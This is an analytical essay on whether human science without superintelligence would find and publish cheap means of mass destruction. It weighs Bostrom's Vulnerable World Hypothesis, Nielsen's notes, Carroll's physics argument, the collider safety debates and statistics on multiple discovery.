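# Would science without superintelligence find and publish discoveries that enable mass destruction?

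## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Some people who think about technology and catastrophe hold that if a cheap way to destroy cities or whole civilizations is physically possible, science will eventually find it, whoever does the research. On this view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including research, would mainly change when the discovery happens. Others think human scientists might take centuries to find it, never find it, or find it and withhold the result. The disagreement is partly about physics and biology and partly about how scientists and governments behave. Much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which begins with an alternative history of the atomic bomb.

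### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by the great nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. A real atomic bomb needs material that is very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that Szilard had seen how to make one from a few common household items.

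Szilard would want above all to keep the discovery secret, but would have no good way to do it. Other physicists working on related questions would probably come across the same answer. If he asked them to stop publishing without giving a reason, few would listen, but giving the reason would reveal the discovery to more people.

Bostrom then supposes that Szilard, with Albert Einstein's help, persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban properly because the explanation is itself an information hazard (a risk that arises from the spread of true information). University departments close, and the physicists who are locked out try to guess the secret. Some guess right, and some of those want to impress a colleague by revealing it. Someone who thinks the ban is a mistake publishes the secret, a careless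 government employee lets something slip, or a spy takes it abroad. In the unlikely event that none of this happens, scientists in another country work it out independently.

In the story, after the first few cities are destroyed, the authorities try to confiscate the ingredients, which are everywhere. In the optimistic ending, people live without electricity and under constant surveillance, with on-the-spot executions for possession. In the pessimistic one, society splits into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then the danger remains, because survivors may pass on the idea or later physicists may rediscover it. Bostrom and van der Merwe tell much the same story in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for the magazine *Aeon*.

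This story is weak evidence. Its leaks are all believable, but Bostrom invented them, and he doesn't estimate how often or how fast such secrets get out. (The real Szilard did ask his colleagues to keep quiet about fission, with partial success.) The story also begins after Szilard has made the discovery, so it doesn't address whether such discoveries exist or how hard they are to make. Its strength is the dilemma about whom to tell, which doesn't depend on any detail of nuclear physics.

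### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care. Once a ball is drawn, it cannot be put back. If the urn holds a black ball and research continues, he writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out".

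That sentence is more or less the claim under examination, and Bostrom spends very little time defending it. It persuades partly through the image of the urn. Anyone who keeps drawing from an urn with a limited number of balls will empty it, but it is far from obvious that research works like this. Bostrom admits that the metaphor is crude and suggests changes. The balls might differ in texture, so that a researcher gets a hint of a ball's colour before drawing it. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn would have to be long and narrow, because some technologies must come before others, and many people would be drawing from it in competition for money, glory and citations, rather than one person drawing carefully. Hints of danger would let people leave some balls alone, but any one person's restraint would count for less with so many others drawing.

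The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will sooner or later gain capabilities that make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom gives it three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act.
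- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are involved.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

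Bostrom also defines "devastation": any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. The loss of a single city would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Easy nukes meet it because hundreds of people, acting separately, might each destroy a city.

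He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many ordinary actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
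- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off the catastrophe by accident. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment might convert ordinary matter into a destructive form.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and adds that on the available evidence nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He also discusses remedies, including far stronger policing and global governance, but these are a separate matter from whether the hypothesis is true.

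In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite position the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, with many possible positions between them.

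Nielsen's term "recipe for ruin" fits the present question best. It means a simple, easily carried out and immensely destructive procedure that is nearly impossible to govern. The term is narrower than "black ball", which also covers a technology that rewards whichever superpower strikes first, though that is hardly a recipe an individual could follow. Recipes for ruin belong with Type 1.

Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through fears about superintelligence, and prefers to consider it on its own merits first. The claim about inevitable discovery should be treated the same way. It concerns findings in physics, chemistry and biology, and a superintelligence is relevant to it as a researcher. The claim doesn't cover whether such a system might itself attack or displace people, or the ideologies and institutional designs that Bostrom, who uses the word "technology"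 very broadly, would also count as black balls.

### Older versions of the worry

People have asked who should control dangerous discoveries for centuries. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a fable from the 1620s, imagines a college for "the interpreting of Nature". According to the lecture *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, its members meet to decide which inventions to publish, and swear an oath to withhold harmful ones, even from the state if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, traced the danger to the pace of technical progress on a planet too small and too poorly organized to absorb it. He thought banning particular technologies would not help, because the sciences are so intertwined that only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would work in the long run. Von Neumann was writing mostly about states, while Bill Joy (2000),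 in *Why the future doesn't need us*, focused on individuals and small groups. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", in which genetics, nanotechnology and robotics let small groups cause catastrophes without large facilities or rare materials. Three years later the astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, gave present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100.

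### Four links

The disaster that the claim predicts can happen only if a recipe for ruin exists, people find it, it becomes public, and many people can use it.

Whether discoveries that enable mass destruction exist depends on accidents of history as well as on physics and a civilization's level of technology. For example, whether a given microbe can start a pandemic depends a good deal on which immune systems it encounters. Nielsen used to think that, for a given level of technology, physics alone settled the question, but he changed his mind because history matters too.

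Whether science would find such discoveries depends on where researchers look, what tools they have and how long they keep going. The claim therefore needs a time frame, because science could find something in the next five thousand years that it would not find in the next fifty.

The science system is the people, laboratories, journals, funders and states that together decide what gets researched and made public. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, and he describes the system's ethos as getting every ball out as fast as possible and showing it to everyone. That is a fair caricature of university research, but it fits weapons laboratories less well.

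Whether a discovery leads to mass destruction depends on skill, materials and defences, and also on how much harm one success can do. Bostrom compares two cases. In one, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, and most cities probably survive. In the other, the same five people need a year to produce a disease that kills billions, and civilization probably falls within a few years because only one group has to succeed once. He notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

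The table gives a number for each link over the next two hundred years of research without superintelligence. The numbers are invented and only show how the arithmetic works.

| Link | Invented probability | What a superintelligence could alter |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery exists | 0.3 | Not the laws of nature, but new tools and defences could change what counts as cheap or ruinous |
| People find it, if it exists | 0.5 | The speed of the search, and its reach into places where people would not look |
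| It becomes public, if people find it | 0.8 | How many people learn of it, and who decides on its release |
| Many people can use it, if it is public | 0.5 | How much skill a user needs, and how soon protection arrives |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. The multiplication is valid even though the links influence one another, because each probability below the top row assumes that the links above it have held.

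If a superintelligence raises the chance of finding the recipe to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the total rises to 10.8 per cent. But if its owners also keep dangerous results to themselves, so that the chance of publication drops to 0.1, the total falls to 1.35 per cent. The same research ability can therefore nearly double the original risk or cut it by more than three quarters, depending on who controls the results.

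The claim takes existence for granted, since it begins with "if nature allows". That leaves finding, publication and use, which multiply to only 20 per cent on the invented numbers. Anyone who says that the outcome will be the same without superintelligence needs all three to be close to certain for human science on its own. Even at 95 per cent each, they multiply to about 86 per cent. The easy nukes story does not get anyone there, since it assumes the finding and argues only about the leak and what follows. (Type 0 accidents are an exception to the whole scheme. The first laboratory to try the fatal experiment does the damage, so publication and wide use drop out.)

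A defender of the claim can fairly reply that 200 years is an arbitrary cut-off. If the yearly chance of finding the recipe stays constant, a 50 per cent chance over 200 years becomes 97 per cent over 1,000. The longer period makes it much more likely that someone finds the recipe, but it does less to show that someone would use it to cause mass destruction, because people would also have 800 more years to develop protection. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close once people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost, though he adds that for some weapons no protection may ever be possible. The claim that superintelligence changes only the date therefore assumes that the world would be no better defended at a later date.

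## Does nature allow cheap means of mass destruction?

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could follow a simple recipe and build a device that destroys the world. He has asked many people such questions. Many can't conceive that the answer might be yes, but others, including quite a few scientists with a broad view of technology, find it plausible. Particle physics supports at least a partial "no".

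### No unknown forces at ordinary energies

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know every law underlying everyday life at the level of particles and forces. Much of physics is still unfinished, and nobody knows what dark matter is, for example. But he thinks that whatever physicists have yet to find will make no difference to ordinary matter under ordinary conditions. If he is right, nobody will ever build a cheap weapon around an unknown force.

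His argument rests on effective field theory, a framework in which particles are ripples in fields. Such a theory specifies the energies up to which it applies, and below that limit it should hold even in untested situations. Newton's law of gravity came with no such limit, and astronomers learned where it fails only by observing that Mercury's orbit didn't match its predictions. Carroll relies on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for all but the most extreme gravitational fields. Accelerators have tested it up to about 100 billion electronvolts per particle (an electronvolt is a unit of energy used for single particles). Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and the nuclear reactions inside the Sun involve at most about 100 million. Everyday matter is therefore well within the tested range.

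The Core Theory could still be incomplete in two ways. The known fields might behave unexpectedly, though Carroll thinks that would take a gross violation of the whole framework, or there might be fields that nobody has found. His argument against unknown fields relies on a property called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can interact with an electron, then collisions between electrons and their antiparticles must sometimes create it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for traces of such particles in the decay of a known one, the Z boson. They report the result as the number of kinds of neutrino, a particle that hardly interacts with anything. The Core Theory contains three kinds, and the measurement gave 2.984, with an uncertainty of about 0.008. This excludes any unknown particle lighter than about 40 billion electronvolts that interacts with ordinary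 matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. That includes particles that interact very weakly, since only about one of the billion trillion neutrinos that pass through a person's body in a lifetime interacts with an atom there.

Heavier particles may exist, but astronomers would have noticed their mass if they were common. If each had a mass of 100 billion electronvolts, there could be no more than about three per litre of space around us. A new long-range force is no more promising, because experiments show that any such force must be weaker than gravity at distances greater than a tenth of a millimetre, and the gravity between two people is far too weak for them to feel.

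Carroll argues that particles not yet discovered are unlikely to be useful for technology. The most recently discovered particle with a practical use is arguably the pion, found in 1947. Those that remain to be found either need a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to produce them and then decay almost instantly, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He lists some loopholes, such as forces that depend on how a whole object is arranged, and claims only to have good reasons for his conclusion, since proof is impossible in science.

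Most of this is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is narrow. The Core Theory already covers everything in a nuclear bomb and in the smallpox virus. Carroll says that knowing the particles and forces is very different from understanding what large collections of them will do.

### Energy per kilogram

Known matter holds enormous amounts of energy, and the most concentrated forms are the hardest to release. The TNT value in the table follows from the definition of a kilotonne, and the others are rounded textbook values.

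| Store of energy | Joules per kilogram | Compared with TNT | Main obstacle to a sudden release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4 million | 1 | Very little, which is why it makes a good explosive |
| Petrol | 45 million | About 10 times | It needs oxygen from the air, so it usually just burns |
| Fission of uranium | 80 trillion | About 20 million times | Only a few scarce kinds of nucleus sustain a chain reaction |
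| Fusion of heavy hydrogen | 340 trillion | About 80 million times | Nuclei repel one another |
| Matter meeting antimatter | 90,000 trillion | About 20 billion times | There is almost no antimatter to collect |

In a chemical explosive, a small push starts the molecules rearranging, and the heat from each one sets off its neighbours. Nuclear reactions are much harder to start. Nuclei all carry positive charge, and at room temperature they have only a few hundredths of an electronvolt of kinetic energy, far too little to overcome their repulsion, so fusion needs temperatures of many millions of degrees. Fission can start without such heat because a neutron has no charge and can enter a nucleus even when it moves slowly. But few kinds of nucleus can sustain a chain reaction, and separating them from nearly identical isotopes takes a large industrial effort. Antimatter releases its energy as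 soon as it touches ordinary matter, but someone has to make it first, which takes at least as much energy as it later releases.

The energy itself costs little. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a kilotonne of TNT would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. In 2023 dollars, a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion. The need for scarce materials and a large industrial effort has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and Nielsen stresses that nobody could have known in advance that the effort would be so large. The table lists only the obstacles that physicists know about. The same table drawn up in 1930 would have left out the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered two years later.

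### What known laws can still hide

Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." As Nielsen points out, Leahy was well informed. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But nothing in the behaviour of ordinary explosives suggests that a lump of metal could destroy a city.

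Knowing the underlying laws doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice what follows from them. Physicists have known the equation that governs water molecules for about a century, and according to Nielsen they still can't derive the laws of flowing water from it. He also mentions public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. It was an entirely new phenomenon, though it had been implicit in existing ideas about computation.

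Nielsen imagines a planet to show how a recipe for ruin might go unnoticed in the same way. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium instead of silica. Magnesium reacts readily, but each grain is protected by a thin skin of magnesium oxide, formed when the air held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then somebody makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites through its skin and burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen. The fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet.

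The inhabitants had been protected mainly by their ignorance of the chemistry. They would have thought such a catastrophe absurd until they understood how it worked, and after that any of them could cause it. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and says somebody should do the detailed calculations.

Even if the chemistry works, the example gives little evidence of how common such planets are. Such a planet needs fuel all over its surface, with only a thin coating to stop it reacting. Earth has a milder version, since forests are fuel standing in air that contains oxygen. Nielsen thinks it is mostly chance that fire is not a recipe for ruin here. With much more oxygen in the air, firestorms like those that followed the bombing of Tokyo and Dresden would be far easier to start.

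The magnesium planet also shows why energy per kilogram can be a poor guide to how much damage a weapon can do. The arsonist needs only a spark, because the rest of the energy comes from the planet itself. Nielsen's other example, Ice-9 from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, needs even less energy. Ice-9 is a form of water that stays solid at room temperature and makes any liquid water it touches freeze into more Ice-9. One crystal in the sea would eventually freeze every ocean. The freezing would only rearrange water into another form with similar energy, so a limit on the energy available to a terrorist would not prevent it.

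The oceans have jostled water molecules about for billions of years without forming Ice-9, which is often taken as evidence that it is impossible. Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring about accidental formation but not about deliberate design. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with their size, so chance explores only a tiny part of them. If every water molecule in the oceans had produced a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, that would make roughly 10⁷⁶ attempts, which is a very generous estimate. An arrangement that requires 130 choices, each with four options, has about 10⁷⁸ possible versions. Even if every attempt were different, the oceans would have tried only about 1 per cent of them. A chemist who understood water could go straight to the promising arrangements.

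The point about directed search applies less well to living things, because evolution is not a blind search either. For billions of years, natural selection has favoured organisms that spread, though not organisms that destroy as much as possible, and it can only build on what already exists. Nielsen's nearest precedent for Ice-9 is biological. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the air held only traces of oxygen, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis and began to release oxygen. It was very likely poisonous to much of the life around them and caused a mass extinction. The process was far slower than in Vonnegut's novel, but it needed no rare material, and nothing alive at the time could stop it.

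If recipes for ruin exist on Earth, they are more likely to be in biology than in nuclear physics. An organism finds its own fuel and copies itself, while a bomb releases only the energy its makers put into it. Biologists have recently worried about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, for similar reasons. In biology, more than in other fields, whether such recipes exist also depends on circumstances such as existing immunity.

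People can also change the circumstances on purpose. Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, on things like safer materials and systems that detect and fight fires. He now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at great expense, and he thinks bioengineering has since made smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction.

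No published example proves that nature allows cheap means of mass destruction, but that is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Nielsen points out that the most convincing way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists would be to describe it in detail, which would create the danger. Anyone responsible who found one would keep quiet or describe it so vaguely that sceptics could dismiss it, so we would expect responsible people to publish no convincing example whether or not such a recipe exists.

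### Friendly worlds and urns

Nielsen calls the view opposite to Bostrom's the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that devastation is extremely unlikely, which is a stronger claim than merely denying Bostrom's hypothesis that devastation is extremely likely. Someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent, for example, accepts neither hypothesis.

Nielsen held the friendly view for most of his life without examining it, and he thinks most people who work on advanced technology still do. The view made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult. He has also met people who refuse to discuss the question, and he counts them as choosing the friendly view without arguing for it. That is a little unfair, since someone can decline to guess about unknown technologies without assuming they're all safe. But he is right that the friendly view needs an argument as much as the vulnerable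 one does. Carroll's work provides part of that argument for unknown forces, but I know of nothing comparable for unknown combinations of familiar matter.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to distrust guesses of either kind. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he argues that the future of civilization is unpredictable in principle because it depends on future knowledge, and anyone who could predict that knowledge would already have it. A forecaster in 1900 could not have accounted for nuclear power. Even if someone had told her about it, she might have predicted that the world would burn much less fossil fuel and avoid global warming. She would still have been wrong, because she could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power. Deutsch also denies that scientific theories have probabilities.

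These views count against Bostrom's urn analogy. Past discoveries are not a sample from a fixed stock, as balls drawn from an urn are. What people learn later also affects whether an earlier discovery is ruinous. For example, a cheap way to start an epidemic would be much less of a black ball if people could make a vaccine in a week.

Deutsch's objection works equally well against anyone who claims to know the proportion of black balls and anyone who claims to know that there are none. We still have to decide what to do, and Deutsch told Walker that he was not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory, which uses probabilities to choose between actions.

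### What survival so far shows

Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the remaining risk from that record. The rule assumes that every year carries the same unknown chance of a black ball, *p*, and that, before looking at the record, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without a black ball, the chance of one in the next year is then 1/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 80, roughly the time since Hiroshima, that is 1/82, or 1.2 per cent. On the same assumptions, the chance of getting through another *m* years without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of a black ball in the next hundred years is 1 − 81/181, or about 55 per cent.

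The 55 per cent figure is close to worthless. If the count starts with Bacon's *New Atlantis*, 400 years ago, the chance of a disaster in the next century falls to 20 per cent. Whatever the starting date, the rule gives about even odds of a disaster over a future period as long as the past one. It also assigns zero probability to a friendly world, because *p* = 0 is a single point on a continuous range. If we initially give a friendly world an even chance, 80 years without a disaster raise that chance to 81 in 82, and the risk for the next century drops to about 0.7 per cent. Both calculations use the same record, so nearly all of the difference between 55 per cent and 0.7 per cent comes from what we assumed beforehand.

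Survivors also see a biased record. Suppose every civilization at our level faces a 10 per cent chance of destruction each year. About one in 4,600 would last 80 years, so a universe that started with a million of them would still have roughly 220. Those survivors would have the same clean record as civilizations in a perfectly safe universe. Some philosophers reply that our existence is still evidence of safety, because we were much more likely to be here if the universe is safe. Others answer that it isn't, because nobody could have observed the alternative. The dispute is unresolved, so a clean record is an unreliable reason for confidence.

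The bias is weaker for smaller disasters. An event that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would leave 85 per cent of the world's population alive to observe it. No invention has caused such a disaster on its own since 1945, which is evidence of safety, but only for the technologies that people have had so far. Near misses are evidence of danger, and Nielsen counts at least two occasions on which one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

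In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is worse than Bostrom's devastation. The figure covers much more than recipes for ruin, but it leaves out engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, which he estimates separately. It is his own well-informed judgement rather than a calculation from data.

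### When the experiment could be the disaster

Experiments that might cause one of Bostrom's Type 0 accidents have usually been expensive, so they are poor examples of recipes for ruin. But they provide the best record of scientists trying to work out in advance whether nature allows a catastrophe.

In 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. Nuclear reactions would spread through the air only if they released energy faster than the heated air lost it. The physicists correctly concluded that this would not happen.

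Eight years later, weapons scientists at Los Alamos made a serious mistake about a closely related question. According to Nielsen, the designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, expected a blast equivalent to 6 megatons of TNT, but the bomb released 15. They had assumed that one isotope in the fuel would stay inert, but it contributed most of the energy. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen is glad that they made their mistake in this calculation rather than in the nitrogen one.

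Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a general problem. When an expert report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall chance, let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and never both, so the two chances add up:

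P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that the report's figure for P(X | A) is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall chance is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

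One in a thousand is not a pessimistic rate for mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or somebody miscalculated. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on a wrong background theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The yield calculation for Castle Bravo was wrong because the scientists understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model.

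Particle accelerators have tested this. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays produce similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

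Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Survival proves little by itself, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole able to swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each covering for a failure of the one before:

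- Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would make charged black holes too, and those would already have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage.
- If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

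They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure applies only if nobody has made a mistake, and the chance of a mistake in any human argument is greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues calculate that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They found no good case for such a low figure and wanted further analysis before the collider started.

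Their conclusion depends heavily on that last quantity, which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the Brookhaven argument, the estimated risk went down, which suggests that a mistake in a safety report need not bring much danger with it. Independent arguments also help a great deal. If three arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and their failures were truly unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million cases. (That the Large Hadron Collider has since run without incident proves less than one would like, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.)

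Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong, they say, a reported risk of one in a billion should still be raised to about one in ten million.

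The correction matters only for estimates close to zero. It raises a risk of one in a billion to one in a million, but hardly changes a risk of 10 per cent. It therefore applies to Carroll's case against unknown forces, where most of the remaining doubt lies in the loopholes he lists. For undiscovered recipes within known physics and biology, nobody has produced an estimate nearly low enough for the correction to matter.

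## Would human scientists find them without superintelligence?

People might never discover a recipe for ruin, even if one exists. The usual argument that someone will eventually find it combines a conjecture by Bostrom with the historical observation that several people often make the same discovery independently.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He called this the technological completion conjecture, and he counted a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

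The conjecture is about capabilities rather than inventions. For example, airships and aeroplanes both provide the capability to cross an ocean by air. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* has a looser version, in which people obtain every technological capability that physics allows. This version omits the words "important" and "basic", which make the original easier to defend.

Bostrom thinks that even capabilities researchers neglect will arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first where you pour it, but if you keep pouring, the box fills.

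He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop even with indefinitely long effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. He also offers a weaker version, that people will obtain most of the important capabilities in the long run, and points out that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

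The conjecture may not fully fit recipes for ruin. People have been able to destroy cities since 1945, so in one sense the capability already exists. A recipe for ruin would make it cheap and simple, and it is unclear whether "cheaply" is part of a basic capability. Bostrom's point about easy routes is more worrying than the conjecture. If general progress keeps reducing the effort that everything takes, somebody may find a cheap method without looking for one.

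### What multiple discovery shows

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Such exceptions occur partly because others who would have reached a result stop pursuing it once it is published.

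Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that other people would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. If he was right, losing any one scientist, even a genius, makes little difference in the long run.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* reports that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery. Two people who both "discovered the conservation of energy" may have had different ideas. This matters to historians but less so here, because two different discoveries that enable mass destruction would be equally bad.

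A more serious problem is that these lists of multiple discoveries contain only successes, so they cannot include discoveries that nobody has made. Merton himself wrote that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has properly identified, because we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed.

A simple chance model gives an idea of how many are missing. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get several hands and others get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted models of this kind to the historical lists. If a discovery has on average λ independent finders in some period, and each finds it by chance without affecting the others, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* people find it:

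P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

For λ = 1, the chance that nobody finds it is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one person does is also 37 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 per cent.

| Average number of finders | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

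If possible discoveries have an average of one finder each, 42 per cent of those that are made have more than one finder. A historian could find many such multiples and conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries. The average has to be about three for a particular discovery to have a 95 per cent chance of being made.

The lists allow a rough estimate of λ. In Merton's collection, 179 discoveries had two finders, 51 had three and 17 had four. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles should equal λ/3, which makes λ about 0.85. The ratio of quadruples to triples should equal λ/4, which makes it about 1.3. The share of discoveries that nobody made would be 43 per cent on the first estimate and 26 per cent on the second.

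I wouldn't rely on either figure. Famous discoveries attract more historians, who find more claimants. The two estimates probably also disagree because some discoveries have more people looking for them than others, which the simple model ignores. This variation makes misses more common. If half of all discoveries have an average of 1.9 finders and the other half 0.1, the overall average is still one, but people miss 53 per cent of discoveries instead of 37.

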